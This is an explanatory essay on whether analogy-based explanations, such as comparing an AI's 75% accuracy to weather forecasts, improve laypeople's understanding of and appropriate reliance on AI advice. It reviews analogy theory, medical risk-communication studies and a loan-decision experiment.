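# Why analogies may fail to improve people's understanding of AI outputs or their reliance on them, and whether personalisation can help

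## What an analogy is meant to do for someone using AI advice

An analogy-based explanation compares an AI output, or a fact about the AI system, with something the user probably already knows. The idea comes from explainable AI, a branch of research that tries to make the outputs of machine-learning models understandable to their users. These explanations are meant for laypeople who must decide whether to act on advice in a field they have never studied, such as patients who receive a diagnosis or people refused a loan by a bank. Researchers hoped that a familiar comparison would help these people understand the advice and judge when to follow it, but the controlled studies published since 2022 have mostly not found this benefit.

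*It Is Like Finding a Polar Bear in the Savannah!* (He, Balayn and colleagues, 2022) describes a model that examines prostate tissue from a needle biopsy and predicts cancer. The explanation for the prediction is that the tissue contains "cribriform and fused glands", meaning glands with a sieve-like pattern of holes and glands that have run together. A pathologist can use this explanation but most patients can't, so the paper adds an analogy that such glands are a definite sign of prostate cancer, just as a horn on the head is a definite sign of a unicorn.

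The target domain is the unfamiliar thing being explained, here a medical sign. The source domain (some psychologists say "base") is the familiar thing, here a creature from fantasy. The mapping is the set of correspondences between them. The glands correspond to the horn and the cancer to the unicorn, and the relation "is a definite sign of" holds in both domains. A reader who knows how strongly a horn indicates a unicorn can conclude that these glands indicate cancer about as strongly.

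This is a small amount of information, and the reader still doesn't know what a cribriform gland looks like, why it accompanies cancer, or how often the model misreads a slide. He and colleagues think the information is enough for the purpose. They point out that airline passengers decide to fly without understanding lift and drag, and that a lecture on the subject would take effort to follow without improving the decision.

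The target can also be a property of the whole system. In a study of loan decisions, He, Buijsman and Gadiraju (2023, *How Stated Accuracy of an AI System and Analogies to Explain Accuracy*) told some participants that an AI system was 75% accurate, about as accurate as a five-day weather forecast. This analogy uses a familiar weather report to explain an unfamiliar percentage.

### Highlighted features and named concepts

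The sentence about glands already comes from an effort to make models easier to understand. The older and more common method is feature attribution, which marks the parts of the input that counted most towards a prediction, such as pixels in an image or words in a text. Someone who knows the field can tell what a highlighted patch of tissue contains, but a layperson can't.

Concept-level explanations replace the highlighting with human-readable features. If a model classifies a photograph as a bathroom, the explanation might be "towel, toothbrush" instead of highlighted pixels. Laypeople find such concepts easier to follow than raw features, but only where they know the concepts, and in medicine or chemistry they often don't. The patient with the biopsy report knows neither what the words mean nor how much the thing they refer to should count towards the conclusion, and the unicorn comparison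 supplies only the second.

It is the more useful of the two for someone deciding whether to believe a model, because models sometimes make predictions for bad reasons. He and colleagues mention a model that predicts "dog" by attending to the grass around the animal. Anyone who sees "grass" given as the reason can tell that it is a poor one and discount the prediction. People without medical training can't do the same with "cribriform glands". An analogy could fill that gap by comparing the sign to a familiar one of similar strength. But someone who understands the sign must first judge how strong it is, and the user has to take that judgement on trust.

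### How people work out what an analogy means

The standard account of how people interpret analogies is the psychologist Dedre Gentner's structure-mapping theory. In *Structure-Mapping*, Gentner (1983) distinguishes attributes, which belong to one object (the sun is yellow), from relations, which connect two or more (the planet revolves around the sun). Her central claim is that an analogy transfers relations but not attributes. A battery is like a reservoir because both store energy and release it to power something else. Whether both are cylindrical doesn't affect the comparison.

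Gentner and Forbus (2025) illustrate how people match the parts of an analogy with two sentences, "Fido chased Fluffy" and "Fluffy chased Squeaky." The reader first matches the relation the sentences share, chasing, and then matches the participants by role, a requirement called parallel connectivity. Fido corresponds to Fluffy because both chase, and Fluffy corresponds to Squeaky because both are chased. Each item can have only one partner, a rule called one-to-one correspondence, so Fluffy in the first sentence can't also match Fluffy in the second, even though she is the same animal. The relations can be worded differently. If Fido raced around after Fluffy and Mary repeatedly texted Fred, a reader can match the two as forms of pursuit.

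Most domains contain far more relations than anyone would want to transfer, so the theory needs a rule for choosing among them. When physics teachers compare the atom to the solar system, pupils are supposed to conclude that the nucleus is heavier than the electron, as the sun is heavier than a planet, but not that it is hotter. Gentner explains the difference with the systematicity principle, under which people prefer relations that belong to a connected system. Mass, attraction, distance and orbit constrain one another. Gravitational force grows with the product of the two masses and falls with the square of the distance between them, and the lighter body accelerates more, so it revolves around the heavier one. The electrical force in the atom has the same form, with charges in place of masses. Temperature plays no part in this system, so people don't transfer it.

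The last step is inference, in which the reader uses the aligned structures to fill gaps in the target with the corresponding parts of the source. Suppose someone knows that water flows from a beaker to a vial because the pressure in the beaker is higher, and then hears that heat flowing along a metal bar from hot coffee to an ice cube is similar. They can infer that the temperature difference causes the heat flow. Gentner and Forbus call such conclusions "candidate inferences" because they are not guaranteed to be true.

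By these standards the unicorn analogy is thin. It has a single relation, "is a sign of", with no system of causes behind it, so the user can infer little beyond the strength of the sign. But the explanation supplies the source, which spares the user the step where analogical thinking most often fails, remembering a suitable one. *Analogy* (Gentner, 2025), an encyclopedia entry, reports an experiment in which people had to argue a case and could draw on films they had seen. 70% used a film when it resembled the case on the surface, compared with 30% when only the underlying relations matched. A user who is given the source still has to map it correctly and decide whether to believe the result.

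### Similarity, structure and purpose

*The Analogical Mind* (Holyoak and Thagard, 1997) gives more weight to what the reader wants from the comparison. It describes a two-year-old, Aaron, whose mother used to kiss his bumps and bruises. When she remarked one morning that her own hand hurt, he answered, "I kiss it." Holyoak and Thagard use this exchange to explain three constraints on analogy.

Similarity brought the old episodes to Aaron's mind, since they too involved an injury to a loved one. Structure determined the roles. His mother was now the injured person, so she took Aaron's earlier role and he took hers. If he had relied on resemblance alone, he would have matched his mother to herself and told her to kiss her own hand. Purpose led him to think of injuries rather than other mornings when she had dressed him, because he wanted the pain to stop. In Holyoak and Thagard's multiconstraint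 theory, these constraints act as pressures that can conflict until the reader settles on a coherent compromise.

The two accounts largely agree on structure but differ on when goals matter. Under Gentner's 1983 rules, the mapping depends only on the form of the reader's knowledge, and the reader judges afterwards whether the result is plausible or relevant. Holyoak and Thagard hold that goals can alter the mapping itself. They cite an experiment in which students compared the characters of two soap operas whose plots allowed several matches. Students who had to predict a professional intrigue matched the characters by their jobs, while those who had to predict a seduction tended to match the same characters by their romances.

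Knowledge of the source matters just as much. During the Gulf War of 1991, psychologists asked students to match that war to the Second World War. Some matched President Bush to Roosevelt and the United States to itself, while others matched him to Churchill and the United States to Britain. In a follow-up, students first read a short history of the Second World War. Every version was accurate, but emphasising either Churchill or Roosevelt pushed readers towards one mapping or the other.

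Both findings are relevant to AI advice. The writer of an explanation may intend an analogy to clarify a medical term, while the reader wants to know whether to change an answer, so the two may map it differently. And if a few paragraphs of history can shift a mapping, two users who know different things about the analogy's source can draw different conclusions from the same sentence. This is the main theoretical reason to think analogies might work better when tailored to the individual user.

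### A false inference from a sound-looking analogy

Kempton (1986), in *Two Theories of Home Heat Control*, interviewed people in Michigan about their heating. One of them, a well-educated man Kempton calls Bill, compared the thermostat to the gas pedal of a car. He thought that turning the dial higher made the furnace produce more heat per minute, just as pushing the pedal further makes a car go faster. So when he was cold, he might turn the dial up high to get a lot of warm air quickly, and then turn it down again.

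According to the account that heating engineers accept as roughly right, the furnace runs at one speed. The thermostat only switches it on when the room is too cold and off when the room reaches the chosen temperature. Setting the dial to 85 therefore doesn't bring a cold house to 68°F any faster than setting it to 68. Kempton estimated that between 25% and 50% of Americans shared Bill's view.

Bill's analogy is sound as structure-mapping. The dial corresponds to the pedal, the furnace to the engine, and a causal relation connects them on each side, so the analogy's form doesn't reveal the error. Gentner's encyclopedia entry lists the tests an analogical inference should pass: it must be structurally consistent, it must not contradict what one knows about the target, and if there is a goal, it should be relevant to that goal. Bill's inference fails only the second test, which he can't apply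 because he doesn't know enough about the target. A patient reading about biopsies also lacks knowledge of the target, as does anyone else who would find an analogy-based explanation useful.

The unicorn comparison has this kind of flaw. A horn is part of the definition of a unicorn, so identifying a unicorn by its horn can't produce a false positive, but a pattern in a biopsy is evidence that both pathologists and models can misread. A reader who applies the analogy as intended may therefore become more certain of the prediction than is justified.

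### Understanding, trust and reliance

An analogy can help in at least four senses, and a study can find that it helps in one but not the others.

People may feel that they understand, which researchers measure by asking how clear or helpful an explanation was. This feeling can come easily. Bill introduced his account of the thermostat with "I think it's pretty simple really." An experiment described by Gentner and Forbus suggests that the feeling can also come before a reader has worked out what a metaphor implies. The experiment used metaphors that make sense in only one direction, such as "Some salesmen are bulldozers". When people had to answer within half a second, they rated the metaphors and their reversals as equally comprehensible, although they rejected scrambled nonsense. By 1.6 seconds they strongly preferred the right way round. This result concerns hurried reading and doesn't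 show that people with time to think are fooled.

Showing that you understand something is harder than saying so, because you have to answer a question that depends on the point at issue. Someone who understands that a system is 75% accurate should be able to say that about five of its next twenty predictions will be wrong. In *Flowing Waters or Teeming Crowds*, Gentner and Gentner (1983) similarly asked whether people who describe electric current as flowing water are thinking with the analogy or only borrowing its words. To find out, we have to test what people infer rather than ask them to rate how helpful the analogy was.

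Trust is an attitude towards the system, and researchers usually measure it by questionnaire. The loan study by He and colleagues used a standard one called Trust in Automation. A higher score on its "Understanding/Predictability" scale reflects how well people believe they understand the system, but it is easy to mistake for evidence of actual understanding.

Reliance is the behaviour of acting on the advice. It is appropriate when the user follows correct advice and keeps to their own judgement when the advice is wrong. Appropriate reliance is the outcome that matters for the quality of decisions. Over-reliance means following wrong advice, and under-reliance means rejecting correct advice.

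The evidence that He and colleagues review is mixed on whether the other three predict reliance. One group of researchers found that trust and reliance followed similar patterns when people got little feedback on how the model was doing. Another found that people's opinions of a system did not predict how well they performed with it on real decisions. A third found that explanations could encourage blind trust. Understanding might also fail to improve reliance. To use the fact that a system is right three times in four, people need some idea of how often they would be right without it, and they are poor judges of that. Conversely, people's behaviour can look fine when they don't understand the system. In the thermostat example, Bill sometimes set the dial to the temperature he wanted and waited, as a heating engineer would, but he did so because he thought that cranking it up was sinful.

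### Measuring reliance with a two-stage test

If a user and an AI system give the same answer, the user may have followed the advice or may have already held that view. Researchers usually distinguish these possibilities with a two-stage test. Participants first decide a case, such as a loan application, on their own. They then see the same case with the AI's advice and the explanation being tested, and make a final decision. Researchers learn about reliance mainly from cases where the first answer differed from the advice. The test is somewhat unrealistic because it makes participants form an opinion before they see the advice, which a busy user might not do.

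He and colleagues compute several measures from such a test. The agreement fraction is the share of all final decisions that match the advice. It is the crudest measure because it includes cases where the user agreed from the start. The switch fraction is the share of initial disagreements in which the user switched to the AI's answer. Neither measure accounts for whether the AI was right, but accuracy after initial disagreement does, because it is the share of initial disagreements that end in a correct decision.

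The remaining two measures distinguish under-reliance from over-reliance. Relative AI reliance (RAIR) is how often users switched to the AI's answer when they were initially wrong and the AI was right, so a low RAIR means under-reliance. Relative self-reliance (RSR) is how often users kept their own answer when they were initially right and the AI was wrong, so a low RSR means over-reliance.

Suppose a participant judges 20 yes/no cases and at first disagrees with the AI in 8 of them. The AI is right in 5 of these disagreements, and the participant is right in the other 3. The participant switches to the AI's answer in 3 of the 5 cases where the AI is right and in 2 of the 3 where it is wrong, and never changes their answer in the 12 cases where they agreed with the AI.

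| Measure | Calculation | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement fraction | (12 + 3 + 2) / 20 | 0.85 |
| Switch fraction | (3 + 2) / 8 | 0.63 |
| Accuracy after initial disagreement | (3 + 1) / 8 | 0.50 |
| RAIR | 3 / 5 | 0.60 |
| RSR | 1 / 3 | 0.33 |

This participant showed no sign of being able to tell good advice from bad, even though an agreement fraction of 0.85 and a RAIR of 0.60 both look good. They switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the disagreements where the AI was right and in 67% of those where it was wrong. They got 4 of the 8 disagreements right, while someone who switched every time without reading anything would have got 5.

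The overall score leads to the same conclusion. Suppose the AI is right in 15 of the 20 cases, so 10 of the 12 shared answers are correct. The participant scores 13 alone and 14 with advice, while the AI scores 15 alone. A participant who resolved every disagreement correctly would score 18, so this participant gained only one of the five points available from combining their judgment with the AI's.

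RAIR and RSR therefore have to be read together. An explanation that merely makes people more willing to follow the AI will raise RAIR and lower RSR, and one that makes them warier will do the reverse. The two measures indicate better judgement only when one rises without a matching fall in the other. Each person's figures are also unstable because the denominators are so small. In the example, a single decision moves RSR by a third, and participants in the loan study judged only ten cases each.

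Different kinds of analogy therefore have to help users in different ways. A comparison between a system's overall accuracy and the weather forecast is the same in every case, so it can't show users which piece of advice is wrong. It can improve their judgement only if they weigh it against their confidence in their own answer each time. An analogy about the evidence in a particular case, such as the unicorn's horn, could in principle help users tell good advice from bad, if the analogy is weaker when the evidence is weaker and users notice the difference.

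## Analogies for medical risks, where some people were helped

The accuracy of an AI system is a probability, and doctors have long had to explain probabilities to patients. In their loan study, He and colleagues expected analogies to work largely because of research on medical risk. Analogies helped some people in that research, but who benefited varied from one study to the next.

The research starts from the problem that a bare number often does little to change how big a risk seems. In *Overcoming number numbness in prenatal risk communication*, 336 pregnant women judged the size of a "1 in X" chance that a child would have a certain condition. Their answers varied with the severity of the condition, but they were "selectively numb" to the number. Many people also lack numeracy, or ease and skill with numbers. *Presenting quantitative information about decision outcomes*, a guide for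 developers of patient decision aids, cites a national survey which found that a quarter of Americans could not say whether 1 in 10, 1 in 100 or 1 in 1000 was the largest risk of getting a disease, and 30% could not turn 20 in 100 into a percentage.

### Car alarms and flu vaccines

The most encouraging result comes from Galesic and Garcia-Retamero (2013), whose work He and colleagues summarise. Participants worked on medical problems using analogies such as "as a car alarm is to theft" or "as a flu vaccine is to flu". Most people know that a car alarm makes theft less likely but doesn't rule it out, and they can apply that relation to a medical measure they have never heard of.

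The analogies helped people with high numeracy on the difficult problems and people with low numeracy on the easy ones. Galesic and Garcia-Retamero concluded that an analogy helps when the problem is not too difficult for the person and their score still has room to improve.

They also looked at what makes an analogy helpful, and familiarity with the source domain ranked high. Theories of analogy would predict this, since readers can only transfer what they already know about the source. The result is stronger evidence than a helpfulness rating would be, because participants had to solve problems and not just report that they understood.

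### Shifting a judgement and sharpening it

Doctors often explain a small probability by asking the patient to imagine drawing a winning ball from a jar. Barilli, Savadori and colleagues (2010), in *From chance to choice*, tested this comparison in two experiments where people rated how likely an event seemed on a seven-point scale. In the first experiment, the comparison made both catching malaria on a trip to Africa and winning a lottery of one million euros seem less likely, so reassurance about a danger can't fully explain the effect. In the second, on hepatitis A, a "forced" version of the analogy lowered the ratings, but a "weak" version did not.

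He and colleagues give the average ratings for two sizes of risk. The table's last column is invented to show what a more useful result might have looked like.

| Risk | No analogy | Jar analogy | Invented example of sharpening |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 3.5 | 2.5 | 4.0 |
| 1 in 900 | 3.1 | 2.1 | 2.0 |
| Gap between the ratings | 0.4 | 0.4 | 2.0 |

One risk is nine times as large as the other, yet people rated them almost the same, both before and after they read about the jar. The analogy lowered each rating by one point, so the gap between them did not change. This is a shift, meaning that every judgement moves in the same direction, whatever the size of the risk. Sharpening means that judgements depend more on the actual risk, so that people rate large and small risks further apart.

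People misjudge medical risks in both directions, so shifting everyone's ratings the same way won't make everyone more accurate. The guide for developers of decision aids links low numeracy with overestimating risks. *Beyond Fracture Probability*, an article on how to communicate the risk of broken bones, reports that patients often underestimate their risk and mistake a high score of 20% or more for a low or intermediate one. An analogy that lowered every rating would help people who overestimate their risk but mislead these patients further. The ratings alone also can't show whether a shift was an improvement, because nobody can say which point between "extremely low" and "extremely high" is correct for a risk of 1 in 100.

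The same reasoning applies to AI advice. An analogy that raises RAIR but lowers RSR has only made people rely on the system more overall. To calibrate their reliance, it would have to lead them to rely on the system more when it is likely to be right and less when it isn't.

Some of the evidence that raised hopes for analogies shows only that they can shift people's views. He et al. cite two meta-analyses of persuasive messages, which found that metaphors persuade better than literal wording when the source is familiar. But a persuasive message succeeds when people move towards its conclusion, whether or not the conclusion is true. Explaining AI advice is harder, because some of the advice is wrong and the explanation should help users reject that part.

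### Why the jar didn't help

In *The 1-in-X Effect on the Subjective Assessment of Medical Probabilities*, Pighin, Savadori and colleagues asked women in the maternity ward of an Italian hospital to imagine travelling to Kenya, where the risk of malaria was 1 in 200. As an analogy, they asked the women to picture a jar with 199 white balls and one red ball, and said their chance of catching malaria was the same as their chance of picking the red one.

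The source and target match exactly, since both contain the same ratio. This is also the analogy's weakness, because it repeats the number without adding any knowledge that readers lacked. Hardly anyone has drawn enough balls from jars to have a feel for how rarely the red one comes up. He and colleagues mention this lack of everyday experience as a possible reason for the poor results with jars.

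The experiment tested whether the jar could remove a known bias. A risk of 1 in 200 is the same as a risk of 5 in 1000, but people tend to find it larger when they read it as "1 in 200". Without an analogy, 63 women gave average ratings of 3.8 for "1 in 200" and 3.1 for "5 in 1000" on a seven-point scale. In a separate experiment, 81 women all read about the jar, and the bias remained, with averages of 3.7 and 3.1. Unlike in the work by Barilli and colleagues, the jar doesn't seem to have lowered the ratings either, although this comparison is rough because the two groups of women took part in different experiments.

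A picture worked better in another experiment, in which 192 adults judged the risk that a pregnant woman's child would have Down syndrome. Half of them saw an icon array, a diagram that shows each person as a small symbol and marks the affected ones in a different colour. On an 11-point scale, the people without the diagram rated "1 in 10" at 7.4 and "10 in 100" at 5.6, while those with it rated them at 5.9 and 6.0. This is also a kind of sharpening, because the judgements now depended on the risk rather than the wording. However, the picture and the jar can't be compared fairly, since the risks, conditions and participants all differed.

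### Comparison points and cigarettes

Two other studies tested whether a comparison helps people tell different risks apart. In *Using Comparison Scenarios to Improve Prenatal Risk Communication* (Pighin, Savadori and Barilli, 2013), participants read about a woman learning that her baby's risk of a chromosomal anomaly was 1 in 5390, 1 in 770 or 1 in 110. Some participants read only this number, and others also read a scenario with two further numbers for comparison. Each person saw only one of the three risks, so the study tested whether groups who saw different risks gave different ratings.

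The largest of the three risks is about 49 times the smallest, but people's ratings of them differed significantly only with the scenario. The scenario therefore sharpened the ratings, but when the researchers measured numeracy in a second experiment, they found that it helped people with high numeracy and had no effect on people with low numeracy. This may be because the scenario adds two more probabilities, which may not help someone much if they can't make sense of the first.

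Keller, Siegrist and Visschers (2009), in *Effect of Risk Ladder Format on Risk Perception*, used a comparison that needed less arithmetic. They tested risk ladders for radon, a radioactive gas that can build up in houses and cause lung cancer. A risk ladder shows levels of radon as rungs, with the more dangerous levels higher up. One version of the ladder also gave the smoking risk equivalent to each level, and the other did not. Each of 257 people, randomly sampled from the general population, judged a low, medium or high level of radon.

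With the smoking comparison, people with low numeracy and people with high numeracy both generally distinguished the three radon levels. Without it, people with low numeracy distinguished them much less well than people with high numeracy did. The comparison therefore mainly helped people with low numeracy, whom extra numbers had not helped in the prenatal study. The statistical support is modest, because each of the twelve groups (two levels of numeracy, three of radon and two ladders) had only about 21 people, and the interaction between the three factors only just reached significance (p < 0.045).

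Smoking is a familiar source for analogies, but some people know it better than others. IMI PROTECT's *An example of risk ladder*, which describes such a ladder, warns that smokers and non-smokers may perceive the number of cigarettes differently. The same comparison might reassure a smoker who feels healthy on ten a day and alarm someone who has never smoked. Readers may also pay the comparison little attention. Hess, Visschers and colleagues (2011), in *How do people perceive graphical risk communication?*, tracked the eyes of 47 people and found that they concentrated on the risk in question and looked less at the comparison risks.

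### What numeracy changes

Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's explanation can account for both the prenatal study and the radon study, which seem to contradict each other about who benefits. The prenatal risks were hard to judge without help, and only people with high numeracy could use the help provided. The radon ladder was already clear enough for people with high numeracy, so the comparison with cigarettes added little for them. People with low numeracy still had something to learn, and the comparison was in a form they could use.

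This reconciliation comes after the fact, and one can always say that an analogy failed because the problem was too hard for the reader or because the reader already understood it. To test the idea properly, researchers would have to measure how well each person handles a problem without the analogy and then predict who will benefit from it. Of these studies, Galesic and Garcia-Retamero's provides the best support because it directly compared easy and difficult problems.

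If they are right, an analogy can fail to help two people for opposite reasons. Suppose an explanation compares a medical test with a car alarm. It doesn't help a reader who can't follow the question, or one who had already worked out the answer from the percentages. Only readers in between gain. If a third of readers score 12 points higher and the rest don't change, the average improvement is 4 points, which a small study could easily miss. An average close to zero therefore doesn't prove that an analogy helps nobody.

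A numeracy score therefore isn't enough to decide who should see an analogy, because whether a person needs help also depends on the problem. Readers who are lost need an easier explanation, perhaps with a different source, while those who have understood need none. It is uncertain whether any of this carries over to AI advice, since numeracy made no significant difference to reliance in the loan study by He and colleagues.

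### Reviews and later evidence

Recent reviews show that little of this evidence is firm. *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 1* (Ancker, Benda and colleagues, 2025) reports on a project that found 316 eligible articles on communicating probabilities in health. Part 1 covers 218 findings on tasks such as recalling a number, picking the largest of several risks or doing a calculation. The evidence on most of these outcomes was weak or insufficient, partly because the studies' designs differed too much for the reviewers to combine them. Only 20 of the findings concern information added for context, the group where everyday comparisons would most naturally belong.

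Pictures don't always help either. *Effectiveness of Visual-Based Interventions on Understanding Cancer Information*, a systematic review, includes a randomised trial in which bar graphs and icon arrays conveyed breast cancer survival rates no better than well-designed text with numbers. In a non-randomised study from the same review, people grasped the gist best with a meter that served as a visual analogy, but they understood the exact information better with emoji.

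Doctors still use everyday comparisons to explain risks. In the focus groups of *Option talk and risk communication with people with limited health literacy*, one GP described comparing rare events to the chance of ending up under the huge bus that passes through the narrow street outside the practice, but doubted that the estimate was accurate. An expert objected to telling patients that a vaccine is less dangerous than lightning, because the comparison brings in other associations and makes their worries look like nonsense. The participants with limited health literacy, whom doctors would most want such comparisons to help, did not find them useful. Their opinion doesn't measure how the comparisons affect understanding.

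The companion review, *How Point (Single-Probability) Tasks Are Affected by Probability Format, Part 2*, by Ancker, Benda and colleagues, separates how large a probability seems from how well people tell probabilities apart, which resembles the distinction between shifting and sharpening. It confirms that the "1 in X" format, anecdotes, and the choice to describe gains or losses all affect how people perceive a probability. It finds far stronger evidence that presentation changes perceptions than that it changes health intentions or behaviour. Reliance on AI advice is a behaviour, and none of the experiments with jars, comparison points or cigarettes measured whether people made better decisions.

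## Comparing a loan system's accuracy with trains, weather and vaccines

The loan study by He and colleagues measured how people used a number, whereas the experiments on medical risk measured how large a number seemed to them. Earlier research had found that people follow an AI system less often than its accuracy warrants, even when they know how accurate it is. He and colleagues suspected that many users don't understand what the accuracy percentage means. If so, a familiar comparison should make the percentage clearer and help people rely on the system about as much as they should.

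### Ten loan decisions

Participants accepted or rejected loan applications from a public dataset. Each application listed twelve facts, such as income, credit history and loan size. After two practice cases, participants judged ten applications, first alone and then with the system's advice. They earned £1.50, plus £0.10 for each correct decision. The system's stated accuracy was 75%, and its advice was correct in seven of the ten cases.

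People needed the advice because they were bad at the task. In a pilot, 20 people working without it got 43% of the cases right. They got 68% right on cases that were easy for a simple statistical model, but only 20% on the hard ones, where random guessing would average 50%.

The main study had 281 participants in three groups:

- 87 people saw only the advice to accept or reject.
- 92 people also read that the system was 75% accurate.
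- 102 people read the percentage and an analogy. For 36 of them the system was about as reliable as French trains are punctual, for 31 it was as reliable as the five-day weather forecast, and for 35 it was as reliable as the AstraZeneca vaccine is at protecting against covid.

All three sources had a success rate of roughly 75%. The researchers chose them to differ in familiarity, expecting people during the pandemic to know the vaccine best and the trains least. Before collecting data, they registered four predictions. They expected that stating the accuracy would change how much people relied on the system, and that adding an analogy would change it more. They also expected the analogy's effect to depend on the person's numeracy and on how well they knew the source.

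### Lower scores without a change in reliance

None of the four predictions held. The groups did not differ significantly in how often they agreed with the system or switched to its answer, or in RAIR and RSR, which measure under-reliance and over-reliance. They differed only in how many decisions they got right. People who saw an analogy scored 0.48 on average, compared with 0.54 for those who saw only the advice and 0.55 for those who also saw the percentage (p = 0.003). This difference amounts to about two-thirds of a decision over ten cases.

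In their discussion, He and colleagues call this a decline in reliance, but their results show only a decline in accuracy. It is hard to see how the analogy could have lowered accuracy without affecting reliance. Participants saw the analogy only after giving their first answer to each application, so it could lower their accuracy mainly by changing how they responded to the advice, and no measure of that response changed significantly. Several small changes may together have lowered accuracy, or the analogy group may have been worse at judging loans from the start. He and colleagues don't compare the groups' first answers, which would help settle this.

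The paper also describes the general problem as under-reliance, but across all three groups, about half of participants' errors came from siding with the system when it was wrong. The system was wrong in only three cases out of ten, and participants got 52% of the cases right. A rough calculation from these figures shows that their final answers matched about 79% of the wrong advice and only 65% of the right advice. This is partly because their own judgement was poor, since someone who is usually wrong will start out agreeing with most of the wrong advice. Following the system every time would have given them seven correct answers out of ten instead of about five.

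A general propensity to trust automated systems was the only characteristic that predicted reliance. People with more of it agreed with the system more often and had a higher RAIR but a lower RSR, so they were more willing to follow its advice whether it was right or wrong. They scored somewhat better because the system was better at the task than they were. Their trust in this system did not depend on whether they had seen the percentage or an analogy.

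### What participants thought of the comparisons

People who were most familiar with the analogy's source rated the analogy's usefulness at 4.00 on a five-point scale, while those who were least familiar rated it at 2.06. The most familiar group also felt that they understood the system better (3.39 against 2.88). But familiarity had no significant effect on people's reliance or accuracy.

When He and colleagues asked the 102 people in the analogy group why the comparison had or hadn't helped, 57 gave negative answers and 32 gave positive ones. Of the 32 who liked it, 12 valued having a familiar reference point and 10 found the accuracy easier to understand. The complaints were more varied:

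| Reason for finding the analogy unhelpful | People |
|---|---|
| The percentage was clear enough by itself | 14 |
| They didn't know the source | 14 |
| The explanation wasn't specific enough to help with the decision | 9 |
| They distrusted the source | 8 |
| The source had nothing to do with the task | 5 |

A more familiar source would help only some of these people. Those who had never taken a French train might have preferred a comparison with the weather, but no source can help someone who already understands what 75% means. Others distrusted the source, and familiarity could even be the reason. One participant usually distrusted forecasts made seven days ahead and "thought the same of the system". The analogy was about five-day forecasts, so this person had judged the system by a less reliable forecast. They also found it ironic to call the weather forecast 75% accurate.

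An analogy like this should in theory transfer only the success rate, but people also transferred their opinions of whatever the system was compared with, and those opinions differed. Someone who thought French trains were highly efficient distrusted the comparison because it didn't fit their experience. One person said they would accept a vaccine with 75% efficacy and called the explanation strong, while another found the vaccine comparison funny.

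The vaccine comparison is also flawed because the two percentages measure different things. A vaccine's efficacy is how much it lowers the risk of disease compared with no vaccination, whereas a system's accuracy is the share of its answers that are right. Most readers wouldn't need to know this to get the general idea.

To choose a good analogy for a user, the designer would need to know how reliable the user believes the familiar thing to be and what feelings it brings up, as well as what the user knows about. If a person thinks the weather forecast is right half the time, "about as accurate as the weather forecast" suggests an accuracy of 50% and contradicts the figure shown beside the phrase.

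### Giving everyone all three comparisons

He and colleagues wondered whether such personal differences had hidden an effect. In a follow-up study, 248 new participants each judged twelve loan applications, four with each analogy. Before each set of four, they rated that analogy's source on six-point scales. The usefulness ratings in the table come from the main study, which used a five-point scale.

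| Source | Familiarity | Trust | Confidence in estimating its reliability | Usefulness in the main study |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| French trains | 1.70 | 3.57 | 2.77 | 2.42 |
| Five-day forecast | 5.08 | 3.85 | 3.79 | 3.74 |
| AstraZeneca vaccine | 4.65 | 4.36 | 4.00 | 3.34 |

Despite the large differences in familiarity, people relied on the system to much the same extent with all three analogies, and their accuracy did not differ significantly either. The only significant link between people's ratings of a source and their reliance was that those who felt more confident about estimating its reliability had a slightly higher RAIR. The correlation was 0.087, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation.

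This counts against the simplest form of personalisation, in which a designer asks what each user knows and puts it into the same sentence. The follow-up comes close to testing this directly, because each person judged loans with both a source they barely knew and one they knew well. A personally chosen source could hardly be much more familiar than the weather forecast, which scored 5.08 out of 6 for familiarity. If raising familiarity from 1.70 to 5.08 made no difference to people's reliance, raising it to 6 probably wouldn't either.

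A likely reason is that all three analogies repeated the accuracy percentage shown next to them. Someone who knew nothing about French trains could ignore that analogy and read "75%" instead. Even people who knew weather forecasts well learned only that the system was about as accurate as a forecast, which told them nothing new about the loan application in front of them.

Every participant in the follow-up saw analogies, so it can't show whether the analogies helped or harmed people compared with the percentage alone. It also measured reliance on each source with only four cases, and the system was wrong in one of them. A person's RSR for a given source therefore depended on at most one decision, so the study could easily have missed a small improvement in spotting bad advice.

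### Stated accuracy in other experiments

Stating the system's accuracy as a percentage, without an analogy, didn't change people's reliance in the loan study, although it had in an earlier one. In *Understanding the Effect of Accuracy on Trust in Machine Learning Models*, Yin, Wortman Vaughan and Wallach (2019) asked people to predict, with a model's help, whether someone would want to see their date again. According to He and colleagues' summary, people who didn't know the model's accuracy agreed with it in about 75% of their final decisions and switched to its answer in 30% of disagreements. A stated accuracy of 60% or 70% made no difference. Stating 90% or 95% raised agreement, but only to 80%.

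People therefore responded to the stated accuracy, but only weakly. He and colleagues add that agreement was around 80% even when the stated accuracy was 50%, which is no better than chance for a yes/no question. The effect of the stated accuracy also disappeared once participants learned, halfway through, how well the model was actually performing.

Rechkemmer and Yin (2022), in *When Confidence Meets Accuracy*, returned to dating predictions. According to *Exploring the Impact of Explainable AI and Cognitive Capabilities on Users' Decisions* (2025), they found that a higher stated accuracy increased agreement, switching and self-reported trust. The 2025 paper contrasts this with the loan study, but both results can be right. In the loan study, He and colleagues tested only one figure, 75%, to avoid a system so accurate that people would follow it without thinking. That figure is close to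 the range in which Yin and colleagues had also found no effect. The loan study therefore can't show whether an analogy would help people tell a system that is 60% accurate from one that is 95% accurate. Comparing two such systems would have tested sharpening, as the experiments that asked people to rate small and large medical risks did.

A more recent experiment also found that people who knew an AI's accuracy gave up most of the benefit of using it. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), participants knew that an AI was right about 76% of the time. They answered 37.0% of the questions correctly alone and 49.8% after seeing the AI's answers. After they also saw explanations, their accuracy was 48.8%, although their confidence had risen. The experiment seems to have been small, since its test statistics imply about 27 participants.

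### Two explanations for the poor results

He and colleagues think participants overestimated their own skill. Someone who expects to get 80% of the loans right will see little reason to defer to a system that gets 75%, however well they understand the percentage. Yin and colleagues' results offer some support, because their participants relied more on the model after seeing its score alongside their own generally lower score. He and colleagues also point out that people with high numeracy relied on the loan system less and scored lower, perhaps because they were comfortable with numbers. But the differences were not significant, and elsewhere in the paper the researchers decline to draw conclusions from them.

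The larger problem is that nobody asked participants how well they thought they were doing. Even if they overrated themselves, this would explain why all three groups did worse than the system, but not why the analogy group did worst, unless the analogy made people more overconfident. It isn't clear why a comparison with trains would do that.

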